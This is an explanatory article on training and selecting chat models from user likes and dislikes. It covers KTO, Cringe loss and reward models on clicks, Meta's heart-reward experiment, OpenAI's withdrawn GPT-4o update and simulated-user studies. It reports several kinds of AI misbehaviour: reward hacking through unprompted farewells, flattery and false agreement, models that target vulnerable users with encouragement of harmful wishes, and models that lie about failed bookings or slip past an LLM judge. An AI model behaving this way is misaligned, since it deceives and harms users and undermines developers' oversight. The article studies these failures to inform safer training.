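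The choice of options matters, however. None of BlenderBot 3's four reasons covers a false statement, so a user who spotted the wrong growth figure would have had to choose "nonsensical" or "other". An assistant that people use for factual work should obviously offer "incorrect", along with "too long", "refused without good reason" and "technical problem". A long menu will put some people off, and others will pick whatever comes first. When a user chooses "incorrect", the developer still has to check the facts, because users can be wrong too.

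### Fine-tuning on liked replies

The simplest way to train on thumbs is to keep the liked replies and discard everything else. Supervised fine-tuning then minimises $-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over the liked replies, which makes each of them more probable. This method doesn't need a reward model or a second reply to the same prompt for comparison.

Keeping only liked replies improves the data modestly. In BlenderBot 3's log, it would reduce the share of bad replies from 17.5% to 10.3% but discard about 98% of the log. A model fine-tuned on the rest would learn to copy the remaining bad replies as faithfully as the good ones. It would also learn only from text that an earlier version had written, so fine-tuning could make its better replies more frequent but couldn't show it answers that the earlier version was unable to write.

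The dislikes also go unused, though they contain the clearest evidence about what to avoid. The remaining methods use them in different ways.

### Training a reward model on clicks

A reward model for thumbs predicts the probability $p$ that a reply will get a like. Let $s$ be 1 if the user liked the reply and 0 otherwise. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss

$$-\big[s\log p+(1-s)\log(1-p)\big].$$

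The loss is largest when the model is confident and wrong. If it predicts a 90% chance of a like and the user clicks thumbs down, the loss is 2.30, compared with 0.11 if it had predicted 10%.

Rare likes make this harder. At Meta's rate of 0.1%, a random sample of a million replies would contain only about a thousand hearts. Han and colleagues oversampled the replies with hearts until they made up 10% of a million training examples. This gave the model far more positive examples, but its predictions no longer matched the real frequency of hearts.

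One can undo the distortion by working with odds. If $\tilde p$ is the prediction after oversampling, the real probability $p$ satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{\tilde p}{1-\tilde p}\cdot\frac{0.001/0.999}{0.1/0.9}\approx 0.009\cdot\frac{\tilde p}{1-\tilde p}.$$

A predicted chance of 50% means odds of 1, which convert to odds of 0.009, or a real chance of about 0.9%. A higher prediction always converts to a higher real chance, so the ranking of replies stays the same.

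Conversion can change the ranking of averages, however. Suppose one chat model gets predictions of 50% on each of two prompts, while another gets 90% and 5%. The first has the higher average, 50% against 47.5%. After conversion, the first model's replies each have a 0.9% chance of a heart, while the second model's have chances of 7.5% and 0.05%, which average 3.8%. A developer who uses average scores to forecast how many hearts a new version will get should therefore convert the individual predictions before averaging them.

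Hearts at Meta were concentrated in personal writing, recommendations and emotional conversations with the assistant, and people often used them to close a chat. Even with oversampling, a reward model can learn to recognise these situations instead of good answers. Comparing replies to the same prompt removes the effect of the topic, but a reply that sounds like a warm goodbye could still score too high. Training could then raise the score without improving the replies, which is known as reward hacking.

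### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO, trains the policy directly on likes and dislikes. Ethayarajh and colleagues named it after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. The loss is

$$L_{\text{KTO}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y-v(x,y)\big],$$

$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x,y)-z_0)\big) & \text{if the user liked } y,\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if the user disliked } y.\end{cases}$$

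The log-ratio $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the logarithm of the policy's probability for the reply divided by the reference model's, so it measures how much more likely the reply has become since training began. The value $v$ rises when the log-ratio of a liked reply moves above the reference point $z_0$ or that of a disliked reply moves below it. The constant $\beta$ controls how quickly the value levels off. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set the importance of likes ("desirable") and dislikes ("undesirable"), and $\lambda_y$ is whichever of the two applies to the reply.

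In theory, $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. Estimating it properly would mean generating many new replies, which is slow. KTO instead pairs each prompt in a small batch with the reply to another prompt, averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero. If training makes a certain kind of text more likely whatever the prompt, $z_0$ rises too and the policy gains little. To gain more, it has to learn what distinguishes liked replies from disliked ones. But $z_0$ is one number for the whole batch, so KTO doesn't fully replace the prompt-specific baseline $V(x)$. If users dislike almost any summary of a dull report, KTO will still count each dislike against the summary.

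The strength of the push on each reply is proportional to

$$\lambda_y\,\beta\,\sigma(\beta z)\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta z)\big),\qquad z=r_\theta(x,y)-z_0.$$

Take $\beta=0.1$, $z_0=5$ and $\lambda_y=1$. The table leaves out the factor $\beta$, which is the same for all replies.

| Log-ratio | $\beta z$ | $\sigma(\beta z)(1-\sigma(\beta z))$ | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.250 | 100% |
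| 15 | 1 | 0.197 | 79% |
| 45 | 4 | 0.018 | 7% |

The reply with a log-ratio of 15 influences training about 11 times as much as the one with 45. The log-ratio is a sum over all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the reply, so a log-ratio of 45 in a reply of 240 tokens means that each token has become only about 20% more likely on average.

If a user liked the reply, a log-ratio of 45 means that the policy has already learned it, so there is little reason to reinforce it further. If a user disliked it, the policy has moved strongly towards a reply it should avoid. This can happen when the reply resembles many others that people liked. The dislike may then be an accidental click, and KTO almost ignores it. KTO also nearly ignores a liked reply with a log-ratio of −35, which is as far below the reference point as 45 is above it.

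The dislike could also be correct. KTO treats a user who noticed the wrong growth figure in an otherwise good summary the same as one who clicked the wrong button, so, like a filter based on disagreement, it can lose careful judgements. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the method may ignore examples that are hard but necessary, and suggest a lower $\beta$ and more passes through the data. With $\beta=0.01$, the reply at 45 gets 96% of the maximum weight, but accidental clicks regain their influence too.

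KTO's protection against wrong labels is limited. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so all log-ratios are zero and a wrong label has as much influence as a correct one. KTO reduces a label's influence only after the policy has learned a pattern that contradicts it. If most users make the same mistake, the policy learns that mistake and KTO reduces the influence of the correct labels instead.

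The flattening seems to help. When Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced it with a logarithmic loss like DPO's, which gives the most weight to the replies that fit worst, scores fell by 11 points on a test of school mathematics and by about 9 on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The training data came from an existing preference dataset, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from ignoring wrong labels.

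The two weights correct for an imbalance between likes and dislikes. The paper recommends choosing them so that the total weight of the likes is between 1 and 1.5 times that of the dislikes. With one like for every ten dislikes, each like would count 10 to 15 times as much as a dislike. A developer who cares more about preventing harm than about pleasing users can give the dislikes more weight.

In one experiment, the researchers discarded 90% of the desirable replies and raised $\lambda_D$ to compensate. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model still outperformed one trained with DPO on the full set of pairs. Another test was more like a log of thumbs, because KTO used only one reply per prompt. GPT-4 rated the KTO model's answers above the dataset's own in 63% of comparisons, against 60% for the DPO model, a difference within the margin of error. KTO therefore doesn't seem to need pairs,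 though these labels were probably cleaner than voluntary clicks would be.

Other researchers have since built on KTO. *MR-Align* (2025) applies it to factual accuracy, and *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts it to models that refine a whole passage at once instead of writing from left to right.

### Pushing down disliked text

A developer can also use unlikelihood training, an older method that lowers the probability of each token in a disliked reply by minimising $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability. The method doesn't specify what should replace those tokens.

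Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, added a replacement. For each token in a disliked reply, the method takes the model's most likely alternatives and randomly draws one of them, favouring the likelier ones. If $s^-$ is the model's raw score for the disliked token and $s^+$ its score for the alternative, the loss is

$$L_{\text{Cringe}}=\log\big(1+e^{\,s^- - s^+}\big).$$

Suppose a disliked summary has reached "sales grew by", and the model gives "12", the next word in the summary, a score of 3 and the alternative "21" a score of 2. The loss is 1.31, and it falls to 0.31 if training swaps the two scores. Liked replies get ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and a constant $\alpha$ sets how much the disliked ones count.

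The example is a favourable one. The loss applies to every token in the disliked summary, so it also makes the company's name and all the correct figures less likely, even though the alternatives may be worse. Adolphs and colleagues say the method assumes a model good enough to offer reasonable alternatives. They also assumed honest labels in their experiments and warn that trolls could supply false ones.

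They tested Cringe by sending toxic messages to a small chatbot. A classifier judged 59.4% of the original model's replies safe, compared with 86.7% after unlikelihood training and 94.5% after Cringe. They then had the model write new replies, labelled them with the classifier and trained again, which raised the share to 99.9%. The same classifier supplied the labels and the final score, which inflates the last result, but Cringe also did better in a test with a different safety tool. On open-ended conversations with a positive or negative label for each reply, Cringe scored slightly higher for overlap with human-written answers, at 17.8 compared with 17.5 for unlikelihood training.

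### Raw clicks and extended clicks

Xu and colleagues tested these methods on thumbs from real users when they trained BlenderBot 3x, the successor to BlenderBot 3. They first compared several kinds of training data on a version with 3 billion parameters. They measured the share of replies that their main reward model classified as good, and how much the replies overlapped with answers written by experts.

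| Training data from the deployment | Judged good by the reward model | Overlap with expert answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 83.3% | 16.5 |
| All the chatbot's replies, treated as good | 84.2% | 16.6 |
| Users' likes and dislikes only | 85.1% | 15.2 |
| Labels from a reward model trained on clicks | 89.5% | 16.8 |
| Likes only, from the main reward model | 90.3% | 16.6 |
| Likes and dislikes from the main reward model | 90.4% | 17.5 |
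| The same, with a second round of training | 94.5% | 17.8 |

Raw clicks also barely improved the first measure, which supports the earlier finding that training a reward model on the clicks and letting it label all the replies works better. The main reward model did slightly better still, but it had also learned from crowdworkers' labels and safety datasets, so the last three rows don't show the effect of thumbs alone.

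Adding dislikes to likes raised the first measure by only 0.1 points but increased the overlap with expert answers. In the second round, the improved model wrote new replies, the reward model labelled them, and the replies and their labels went into training. This helps because an improved model makes different mistakes from those in the old log.

The main reward model produced both the training labels and the score for the best result, 94.5%, so part of the increase may reflect that model's quirks. The 89.5% result is better evidence for extending clicks, because its training labels came from a different reward model.

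Human judgements of the full model, with 175 billion parameters, also show an improvement. Crowdworkers' ratings rose from 85.3% to 88.7% after the first round of training, 90.9% after the second, and eventually 94.4%. Between rounds, Xu and colleagues also added rules to catch repeated phrases and missing punctuation, and discarded labels on which the reward model had low confidence. In a small live test, the share of replies that received a like rose from 2.12% to 3.47%, while the share that received a dislike fell from 1.63% to 1.40%. Users flagged slightly more replies as nonsensical, although crowdworkers found fewer such replies.

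Another experiment showed that using negative examples alone can make replies worse. When Xu and colleagues added unsafe replies to the disliked text for the small model, the share of replies that the reward model rated good fell from 90.4% to 71.3%, and the model often became incoherent. In the most hostile conversations, the share of safe replies rose only from 59.8% to 64.8%. They suspected that the model had learned what to avoid without learning what to say instead. They then gave it polite deflections to copy in unsafe conversations, and used the same deflections as negative examples in safe ones so that it wouldn't overuse them. The share of safe replies rose to 99.6%, and the share rated good returned to 90.4%.

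### Learning to recognise satisfied users

Clicks can also teach a model to interpret what users write. Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, describe SPUR, a method developed at Microsoft for conversations with Bing Copilot. It works in three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads conversations with a like or dislike and lists up to three ways in which each user expressed satisfaction or dissatisfaction.
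2. It condenses these lists, batch by batch, into ten signs of satisfaction and ten of dissatisfaction.
3. For a new conversation, it decides which signs are present and scores each from 1 to 10. The total for dissatisfaction is subtracted from the total for satisfaction.

The signs of satisfaction include thanking the assistant and asking follow-up questions, while repeating a request counts as dissatisfaction. Some signs would mislead a developer who wants to measure accuracy. For example, correcting the assistant politely counts as satisfaction, so a user who writes "thanks, but growth was 21%" could raise the score of a conversation with a wrong answer.

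With about 400 labelled conversations, SPUR predicted users' thumbs with an F1 score of 75.4, a measure that combines the share of predictions that are correct with the share of true cases found. GPT-4 without the learned signs scored 68.3, while a simple statistical model built on numerical representations of the text came close to SPUR, at 73.3. A standard reward model trained on other people's preferences scored only 52.7. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that such models predict user satisfaction poorly, but they tested only one small model.

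They also trained lightweight classifiers to recognise gratitude and negative feedback, and ran them on live conversations for a week. Users gave less praise and made more complaints in their messages than through thumbs. Thumbs alone would therefore give a developer too favourable a picture of this product.

These classifiers score a reply mainly from the user's next message, so they can't score new replies during reinforcement learning, when no user has responded yet. A developer can instead use them to label old conversations, then train a reward model on those labels.

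Later work has tested the approach in other settings. *WildFeedback* (2024) reports that GPT-4 recognised satisfaction in users' messages with 91.7% accuracy and precision and recall of about 73%. Those figures imply that only about 15% of the examples showed satisfaction, so a classifier that never reported satisfaction would be right about 85% of the time. In the comparison for *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025), SPUR did much worse on the same three datasets than it had in its original test. This may be partly because the comparison included a "neutral" label, which SPUR wasn't designed to predict. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) still uses a SPUR-style method as a baseline.

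### Whether silence can count as a dislike

Han and colleagues labelled every reply without a heart as 0. This makes sense for predicting hearts, because the 0 correctly records that the user didn't give one. It also helped them forecast the rate of hearts in A/B tests. But a low prediction doesn't show that users would dislike the reply, since satisfied users often stay silent and react to some kinds of reply more than others.

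Treating silence as a dislike in KTO or Cringe is much riskier, because these methods would train the model to make the unclicked replies less likely. Judging by the crowdworkers' ratings, the label would be wrong for more than four out of five of BlenderBot 3's unclicked replies. Dislikes would also far outnumber likes. With likes on 0.1% of replies, KTO's recommended balance would require each like to count as much as 1,000 to 1,500 silent replies.

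When a user leaves no rating, their next message can sometimes show what they thought of the answer. *BoRP* (2026) includes a five-point scale for how well a user accepts an answer, from 1 for total rejection to 5 for explicit praise. An answer scores 4 if the user offers no praise but asks a logical follow-up question or moves on to a similar task, and 3 if the user shows no view either way. Continuing without complaint therefore counts as mild approval, whereas treating a missing heart as a failure counts the lack of praise against the answer.

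That reading can also be wrong, because a user may ask a follow-up question when the first answer was incomplete. If the user reads the summary and closes the window, there is no next message to interpret. The safest choice is to leave such replies unlabelled, or to estimate their quality with a reward model trained on actual judgements, as Xu and colleagues did.

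## What happens when a model is trained or chosen for user approval

A developer can make user approval the goal of training, rather than just evidence about which replies are good, by rewarding the model for replies that users like. A developer can also choose which version to release by how much users like it. The public evidence on the effects comes from a live experiment at Meta, a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew, a set of simulations, and an analysis of thumbs ratings from Claude's users.

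### Meta's experiment with hearts

Han and colleagues trained three versions of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They scored replies with three reward models. Two were trained on annotator data about helpfulness and safety, and the third predicted hearts. For each prompt, the model wrote four replies and training reinforced the one with the best score, while a KL penalty limited drift. Helpfulness always had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. Hearts had a weight of 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the moderate version and 0.3 in the aggressive version.

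The researchers then assigned Meta AI users at random to the three versions and counted hearts on at least a million prompts per version.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in the rate of hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies in the safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
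| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users were randomly assigned to versions, so the test is good evidence that the reward for hearts caused the extra hearts. The size of the smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 18.7%. The interval for the aggressive version is about 19% to 37%.

The paper's percentages for the loss of helpfulness, 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one, are misleading because scores from a reward model trained on pairs have no natural zero. Adding 10 to every score would leave all the model's predictions unchanged but shrink the 16% loss to about 2%. The difference between two scores is more informative. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 means that annotators should prefer the baseline's reply to the aggressive version's in about 56% of comparisons, and to the moderate version's in about 52%.

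Most of the change was in tone. Replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, while their average length barely changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Someone who wants comfort may well be better off with a warmer assistant, so the extra hearts could partly reflect a real improvement. But the researchers found that their heart model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, so a cheerful summary could score just as well with the wrong growth figure. They concluded that the model was probably useful only for tone and style.

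### The farewell as reward hacking

Because people often used hearts to close a chat, messages containing "bye" in Meta's training data were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. The reward model learned this association, and the policy then learned to say goodbye without the satisfying conversation that normally comes first. In one example, the user greets the assistant, and the assistant's high-scoring reply is that it was nice to chat. In another, the aggressive version answers several lines of gibberish in a row with a goodbye. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

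This is reward hacking, because the farewell raised the predicted number of hearts without giving users more of what the hearts were meant to measure. The training set-up probably made it easier, because each reward model had its own set of prompts. On the heart model's prompts, no helpfulness score penalized early goodbyes, and training on the other prompts could discourage them only indirectly.

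The word "bye" can explain only a small part of the 28% gain. If every added farewell were twice as likely as other messages to get a heart, the rise in replies containing "bye" from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by about 2%. Most of the gain presumably came from the warmer tone. The hack was still large relative to the gain, because per 100,000 replies the aggressive version earned 28 more hearts and wrote about 2,080 more replies containing "bye".

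Han and colleagues saw no repeated goodbyes from the moderate version and classed it as free of visible reward hacking. But it had more than 60% of the aggressive version's extra farewells and only about a third of its extra hearts, so the unwanted habit appeared before most of the benefit did.

The heart model's correlation of 0.95 with live reactions came from ten earlier versions of the chat model, which Meta had not trained directly for hearts. A version trained against the heart model may learn ways to score well that don't please users, so the earlier correlation no longer guarantees a good forecast. In this experiment, the heart model still ranked the three versions correctly, but its scores didn't show that one of them kept saying goodbye.

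The earlier link between hearts and retention also doesn't show that the extra hearts were good for Meta or its users. A model that gets hearts because of its tone doesn't necessarily give people more reason to return, and the paper reports the new versions' effect on hearts, not on retention.

### How many replies an A/B test needs

An A/B test on rare reactions needs a great deal of traffic. Let $p_1$ be the reaction rate of the old version and $p_2$ that of the new one. For a test at the usual 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each group needs about

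$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

replies. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

To detect a 5% relative increase in a rate of 0.1%, a developer would need about 6.4 million replies per group. Here $p_1$ is 0.001 and $p_2$ is 0.00105, so the difference is 0.00005. The numerator is about 0.016, and dividing it by the squared difference, 0.0000000025, gives $n$.

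| Reaction rate of the old version | Relative change to detect | Replies needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 6.4 million |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1.6 million |
| 0.1% | 28% | 230,000 |
| 2% | 5% | 310,000 |

With a million replies per group, as in Meta's calculation, a test can reliably detect changes of about 13% or more. If the moderate version's true gain was 9.7%, the test had only slightly more than a 50% chance of detecting it.

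The formula also assumes that all replies are independent. It therefore underestimates the required number when the developer assigns whole users to a version, since one enthusiastic user may leave many hearts. If each user contributes $m$ replies and the correlation between two reactions from the same user is $\rho$, the required number grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. With ten replies per user and a correlation of only 0.02, the factor is 1.18. Han and colleagues treated prompts as independent. An adjustment of that size would make the 9.7% gain statistically insignificant, but the 28% gain would easily remain significant.

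Small products don't get enough traffic to choose between similar models using hearts, and even large ones take time to collect enough data. But more traffic only makes the estimate of approval more precise. If users like replies that harm them, a test with 100 million replies will favour the harmful version with greater statistical confidence than a test with one million.

### The GPT-4o update

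When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, it used user approval both as a reward in training and as evidence for releasing the update. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday the company had decided something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

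The update had combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One was an additional reward based on thumbs from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that thumbs probably amplified the problem because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

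Each change had looked beneficial on its own. As an invented example, suppose the original rewards give an honest reply a lead of 0.20 over a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.08. A developer who tests any one change will find that the honest reply still leads by 0.12. With all three, the flattering reply leads by 0.04, and training will reinforce it. OpenAI did not publish numbers that would show how much the thumbs contributed.

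OpenAI gave a simpler explanation in the post announcing the withdrawal, where it said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". VentureBeat reported a similar explanation from Will Depue, a member of OpenAI's technical staff. OpenAI published the longer account three days later and called it an early assessment. The case is consistent with thumbs causing sycophancy, but it can't separate their effect from that of the other changes.

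It is much better evidence about release decisions. OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mostly worried about tone and style, and nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but no test for sycophancy that a model had to pass before release. Managers gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' vague doubts and released the model.

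In its first post, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception and hallucination (stating made-up things as fact) as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, add tests for sycophancy, and let some volunteers try models earlier. Experts interviewed by Fortune (2025) doubted that small corrections would be enough and said a full solution would require bigger changes to how developers train models.

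### Later reports from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI has since reported that GPT-5, a successor to GPT-4o, is less sycophantic. *Egy korszak véget ér*, an October 2026 article on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, repeats the company's figures. In targeted tests, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6%. In early measurements from real use, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. The figures suggest that developers can reduce sycophancy a good deal without giving up a mass-market product, but they don't show which change in training was responsible or what role thumbs still play.

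Anthropic studied conversations in which people ask Claude for personal guidance and found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of them overall and in 25% of those about relationships. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a figure of 38% from the study for conversations about spirituality. These figures come from an automatic classifier that checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly.

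Anthropic then identified the situations in which Claude tended to give in and used them to write artificial training examples about relationships. Claude Opus 4.7, which was trained on these examples, was sycophantic in relationship conversations about half as often as Opus 4.6. The examples may not explain the whole drop, because successive models usually differ in more than one way. The companies' percentages can't be compared with each other because they come from different tests.

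### Simulated users who reward harmful replies

A company can't ethically let a live product become harmful just to study the harm. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used simulated users instead. Their main model was Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which already had safety training, and other language models played the users and judged the replies.

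The researchers trained the model in repeated rounds of KTO, the method for learning from unpaired thumbs. In each round, the current model talked to the simulated users, then trained on the most satisfying conversations as thumbs up and the least satisfying as thumbs down. They did this in four settings, with about 128,000 different starting situations in total.

| Setting | What pleased the simulated user | What the model learned |
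|---|---|---|
| Talk about personal problems | support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | to encourage the wish, sometimes with practical advice |
| Help with a booking | hearing that the booking had worked, with the error hidden from view | to lie about the booking, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky first step, such as trying smoking | a pleasant experience after taking the step | to leave out the drawbacks and nudge the user towards it |
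| Political questions | agreement | to agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. KTO does not include a deliberate search for new strategies, so the harmful ones must have arisen from small random differences between the model's replies. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed the same problems.

In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. That is plausible for the booking, because nobody could see the error, but not for therapy-like conversations, where many people would prefer good advice. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy-like conversations with a small share of vulnerable users, whose descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their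 harmful wishes, while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. The result held when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, as long as something in the text distinguished the two groups.

Suppose that 98% of users like sound advice and 2% like only encouragement. A model that gives everyone sound advice earns 98% approval, while a model that gives the 2% encouragement and everyone else sound advice earns 100%. Training on approval will favour the second model, and so will a large enough A/B test. In April 2025, 2% of ChatGPT's weekly users would have been 10 million people.

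As a first remedy, they mixed standard safety data into the training. In the therapy-like setting this did little, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. But it did improve the model's scores on public tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking. The tests were already weak, since the manipulative models often scored about the same as the original on two measures of sycophancy and one of toxic language. For the model that targeted 2% of users, there was no difference.

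A second remedy used GPT-4o mini as an LLM judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The versions tested were a simple question about harm, a list of principles, a five-point scale, and using the rejected conversations as negative examples. The judges often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the judge stopped the model from learning to lie about the booking, but the model learned to discourage the trip instead, for example by mentioning the weather. The judge was less likely to detect this. In the therapy-like and political settings, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained.

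One objection is that the researchers wrote the rules for how their simulated users gave feedback. It isn't surprising that a model learns to encourage drug use if a simulated user rewards it for doing so. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the feedback was unrealistic in some settings, particularly the one about risky first steps. They reply that their argument holds even if only a small minority of real users give such feedback, because the 2% experiment shows that a model can find them. They also cite another team's experiment, in which models trained on real annotators' approval learned to mislead them about facts and code. Annotators should be harder to exploit than users, since the model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply.

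The reply is convincing about the direction of the incentive, but it doesn't establish how large the problem would be in a live product. The simulated vulnerable users consistently rewarded harmful responses, and the model got a label for every conversation that was satisfying or unsatisfying enough. Real people rate few responses and are less predictable, and the signs that they are vulnerable may be in messages they sent weeks ago. A company would also combine user feedback with other rewards. But it would have far more data, and a stronger model should be better at recognising vulnerable users.

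### What Claude's users approved

Anthropic has tested part of this on real user ratings. *Who's in Charge?* covers 563,612 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025. Users liked 79.8% of them. Anthropic used classifiers to identify conversations with a moderate or severe risk that the assistant would undermine the user's judgement in one of three ways. It might distort the user's beliefs, for instance by confirming their theory that they are being watched. It might make moral judgements for them, such as declaring a partner toxic. Or it might take over a personal decision, for example by writing a message to a former partner that the user sends unchanged.

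For all three risks, users liked the flagged conversations more often than the average conversation. The paper shows the differences in a chart but gives no numbers in its text. According to the researchers, the pattern was consistent across subjects, so it is unlikely to arise simply because people give more likes when they talk about relationships than when they fix code.

Approval fell well below average when there were signs that a user had already been harmed by adopting someone else's values or acting against their own. Anthropic's summary of the study quotes users who regretted sending a message Claude had drafted. But the classifier often identified these cases by the user's regret, so the low ratings partly reflect how the cases were selected. Users who had apparently come to believe something false still gave high ratings, presumably because they hadn't noticed the error.

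There are reasons to be cautious about these ratings. People choose which conversations to rate, and the researchers expect very good and very bad ones to be overrepresented. A thumb also counted for the whole conversation up to that point, so a user may have liked something other than the risky part. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply.

Timing could also explain some of the difference. The share of likes rose from about 73% in December 2024 to about 84% in October 2025, and flagged conversations became more common over the same period, especially after May 2025. Flagged conversations therefore come disproportionately from months when users liked nearly everything more. If they all dated from June to October 2025, they should be compared with an average of about 83%, not 79.8%. Using the lower average could then produce a gap of three points even if users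 were indifferent to the risky behaviour.

The data do show that users don't reliably rate such behaviour down, so a developer who trained on these thumbs could not count on them to discourage it. A reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies didn't reliably discourage it either. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 draft 3,600 conversations that invited a risky answer and kept the 360 most likely to draw one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and the reward model chose among them. The share of chosen replies that were risky changed little as the reward model was given more replies to choose from.

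Some of the examples suggest users may have good reasons for their preferences. In one, a tired person who hasn't eaten and has a report due asks the assistant to decide what to do next. The reward model gave a higher score to a reply that told the user to eat, take a ten-minute break and then work for 45 minutes. The alternative gave similar advice but left the decision to the user. Most people would probably find the first reply more useful. The paper acknowledges that high ratings may reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else, so not every liked conversation in the flagged group is a failure.

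### Why approval and benefit come apart

One cause is that users rate a response within seconds, but the consequences of sending a confrontational message or quitting a job may take weeks to appear. The regret users expressed in conversations with Claude fits this explanation, though the data can't measure how often people regretted advice without returning to say so.

Hidden errors are a separate problem because waiting doesn't always reveal them. The simulated traveller would eventually discover that there was no ticket, but a person who pastes the wrong growth figure into a slide may never find out. Someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy may see every later event as confirmation.

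People also enjoy agreement for its own sake. A user who asks whether a partner is to blame may like hearing "yes" even if they could recognise a fairer answer. More information would help with the booking, but it wouldn't remove this preference.

These causes don't make approval useless. Whether training on approval helps depends on how benefit and appeal are related among the replies the model could give. Let $B$ be a reply's benefit to the user and $E$ its extra appeal, such as flattery, so that approval is $A=B+E$. If a developer selects replies with high approval, average benefit changes in the same direction as

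$$\operatorname{Cov}(A,B)=\sigma_B^2+\rho\,\sigma_B\sigma_E,$$

where $\sigma_B$ and $\sigma_E$ are the standard deviations of benefit and extra appeal and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. Suppose extra appeal varies twice as much as benefit, with $\sigma_B=1$ and $\sigma_E=2$. If the two are unrelated and both follow a normal distribution, choosing the most approved of four replies raises average benefit by about 0.46. If their correlation is −0.6, the same choice lowers it by about 0.13.

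Users have little reason to find the better reply to a recipe or formatting request less pleasant, so their approval is probably a useful guide. But when a user wants confirmation of something false, the helpful reply is often less welcome. The same thumbs ratings can therefore improve a model on most requests while making it worse on a few, and an average over all requests will mostly reflect the improvement. Anthropic's finding that sycophancy is concentrated in conversations about relationships and spirituality fits this account.

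### What developers can do about it

The easiest remedy is to give approval a low weight. Meta's moderate version kept some of the extra hearts and lost much less helpfulness, but it produced nearly three times as many farewells as the baseline. A weight that is safe in one product may be too high in another, because its effect depends on the scale of the scores and the other rewards. The GPT-4o case suggests that developers should also repeat the test after combining all the changes in an update.

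Han and colleagues suggest a constraint that would address the farewells more directly, in which the heart reward counts only if the reply also has a high helpfulness score. A goodbye would then earn the reward when the user was leaving, but not in response to a greeting or gibberish. They have not tested this, and it would work only as well as the helpfulness model. Anthropic's experiment suggests that an ordinary reward model may not penalise replies that undermine a user's judgement, so a developer would probably need a separate check for flattery and false agreement.

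Delayed feedback could correct for decisions that people come to regret. A company could ask users a week later whether the assistant's advice had turned out well, and OpenAI's promise to favour long-term satisfaction suggests a similar approach. But few people would answer, and those who did might not remember which of several conversations had influenced them. Delayed feedback also would not help users who still believed something false. Retention is easier to record, but people may keep returning because they have become dependent on the assistant. Han and colleagues also warn that such long-term signals are much harder to predict from individual replies.

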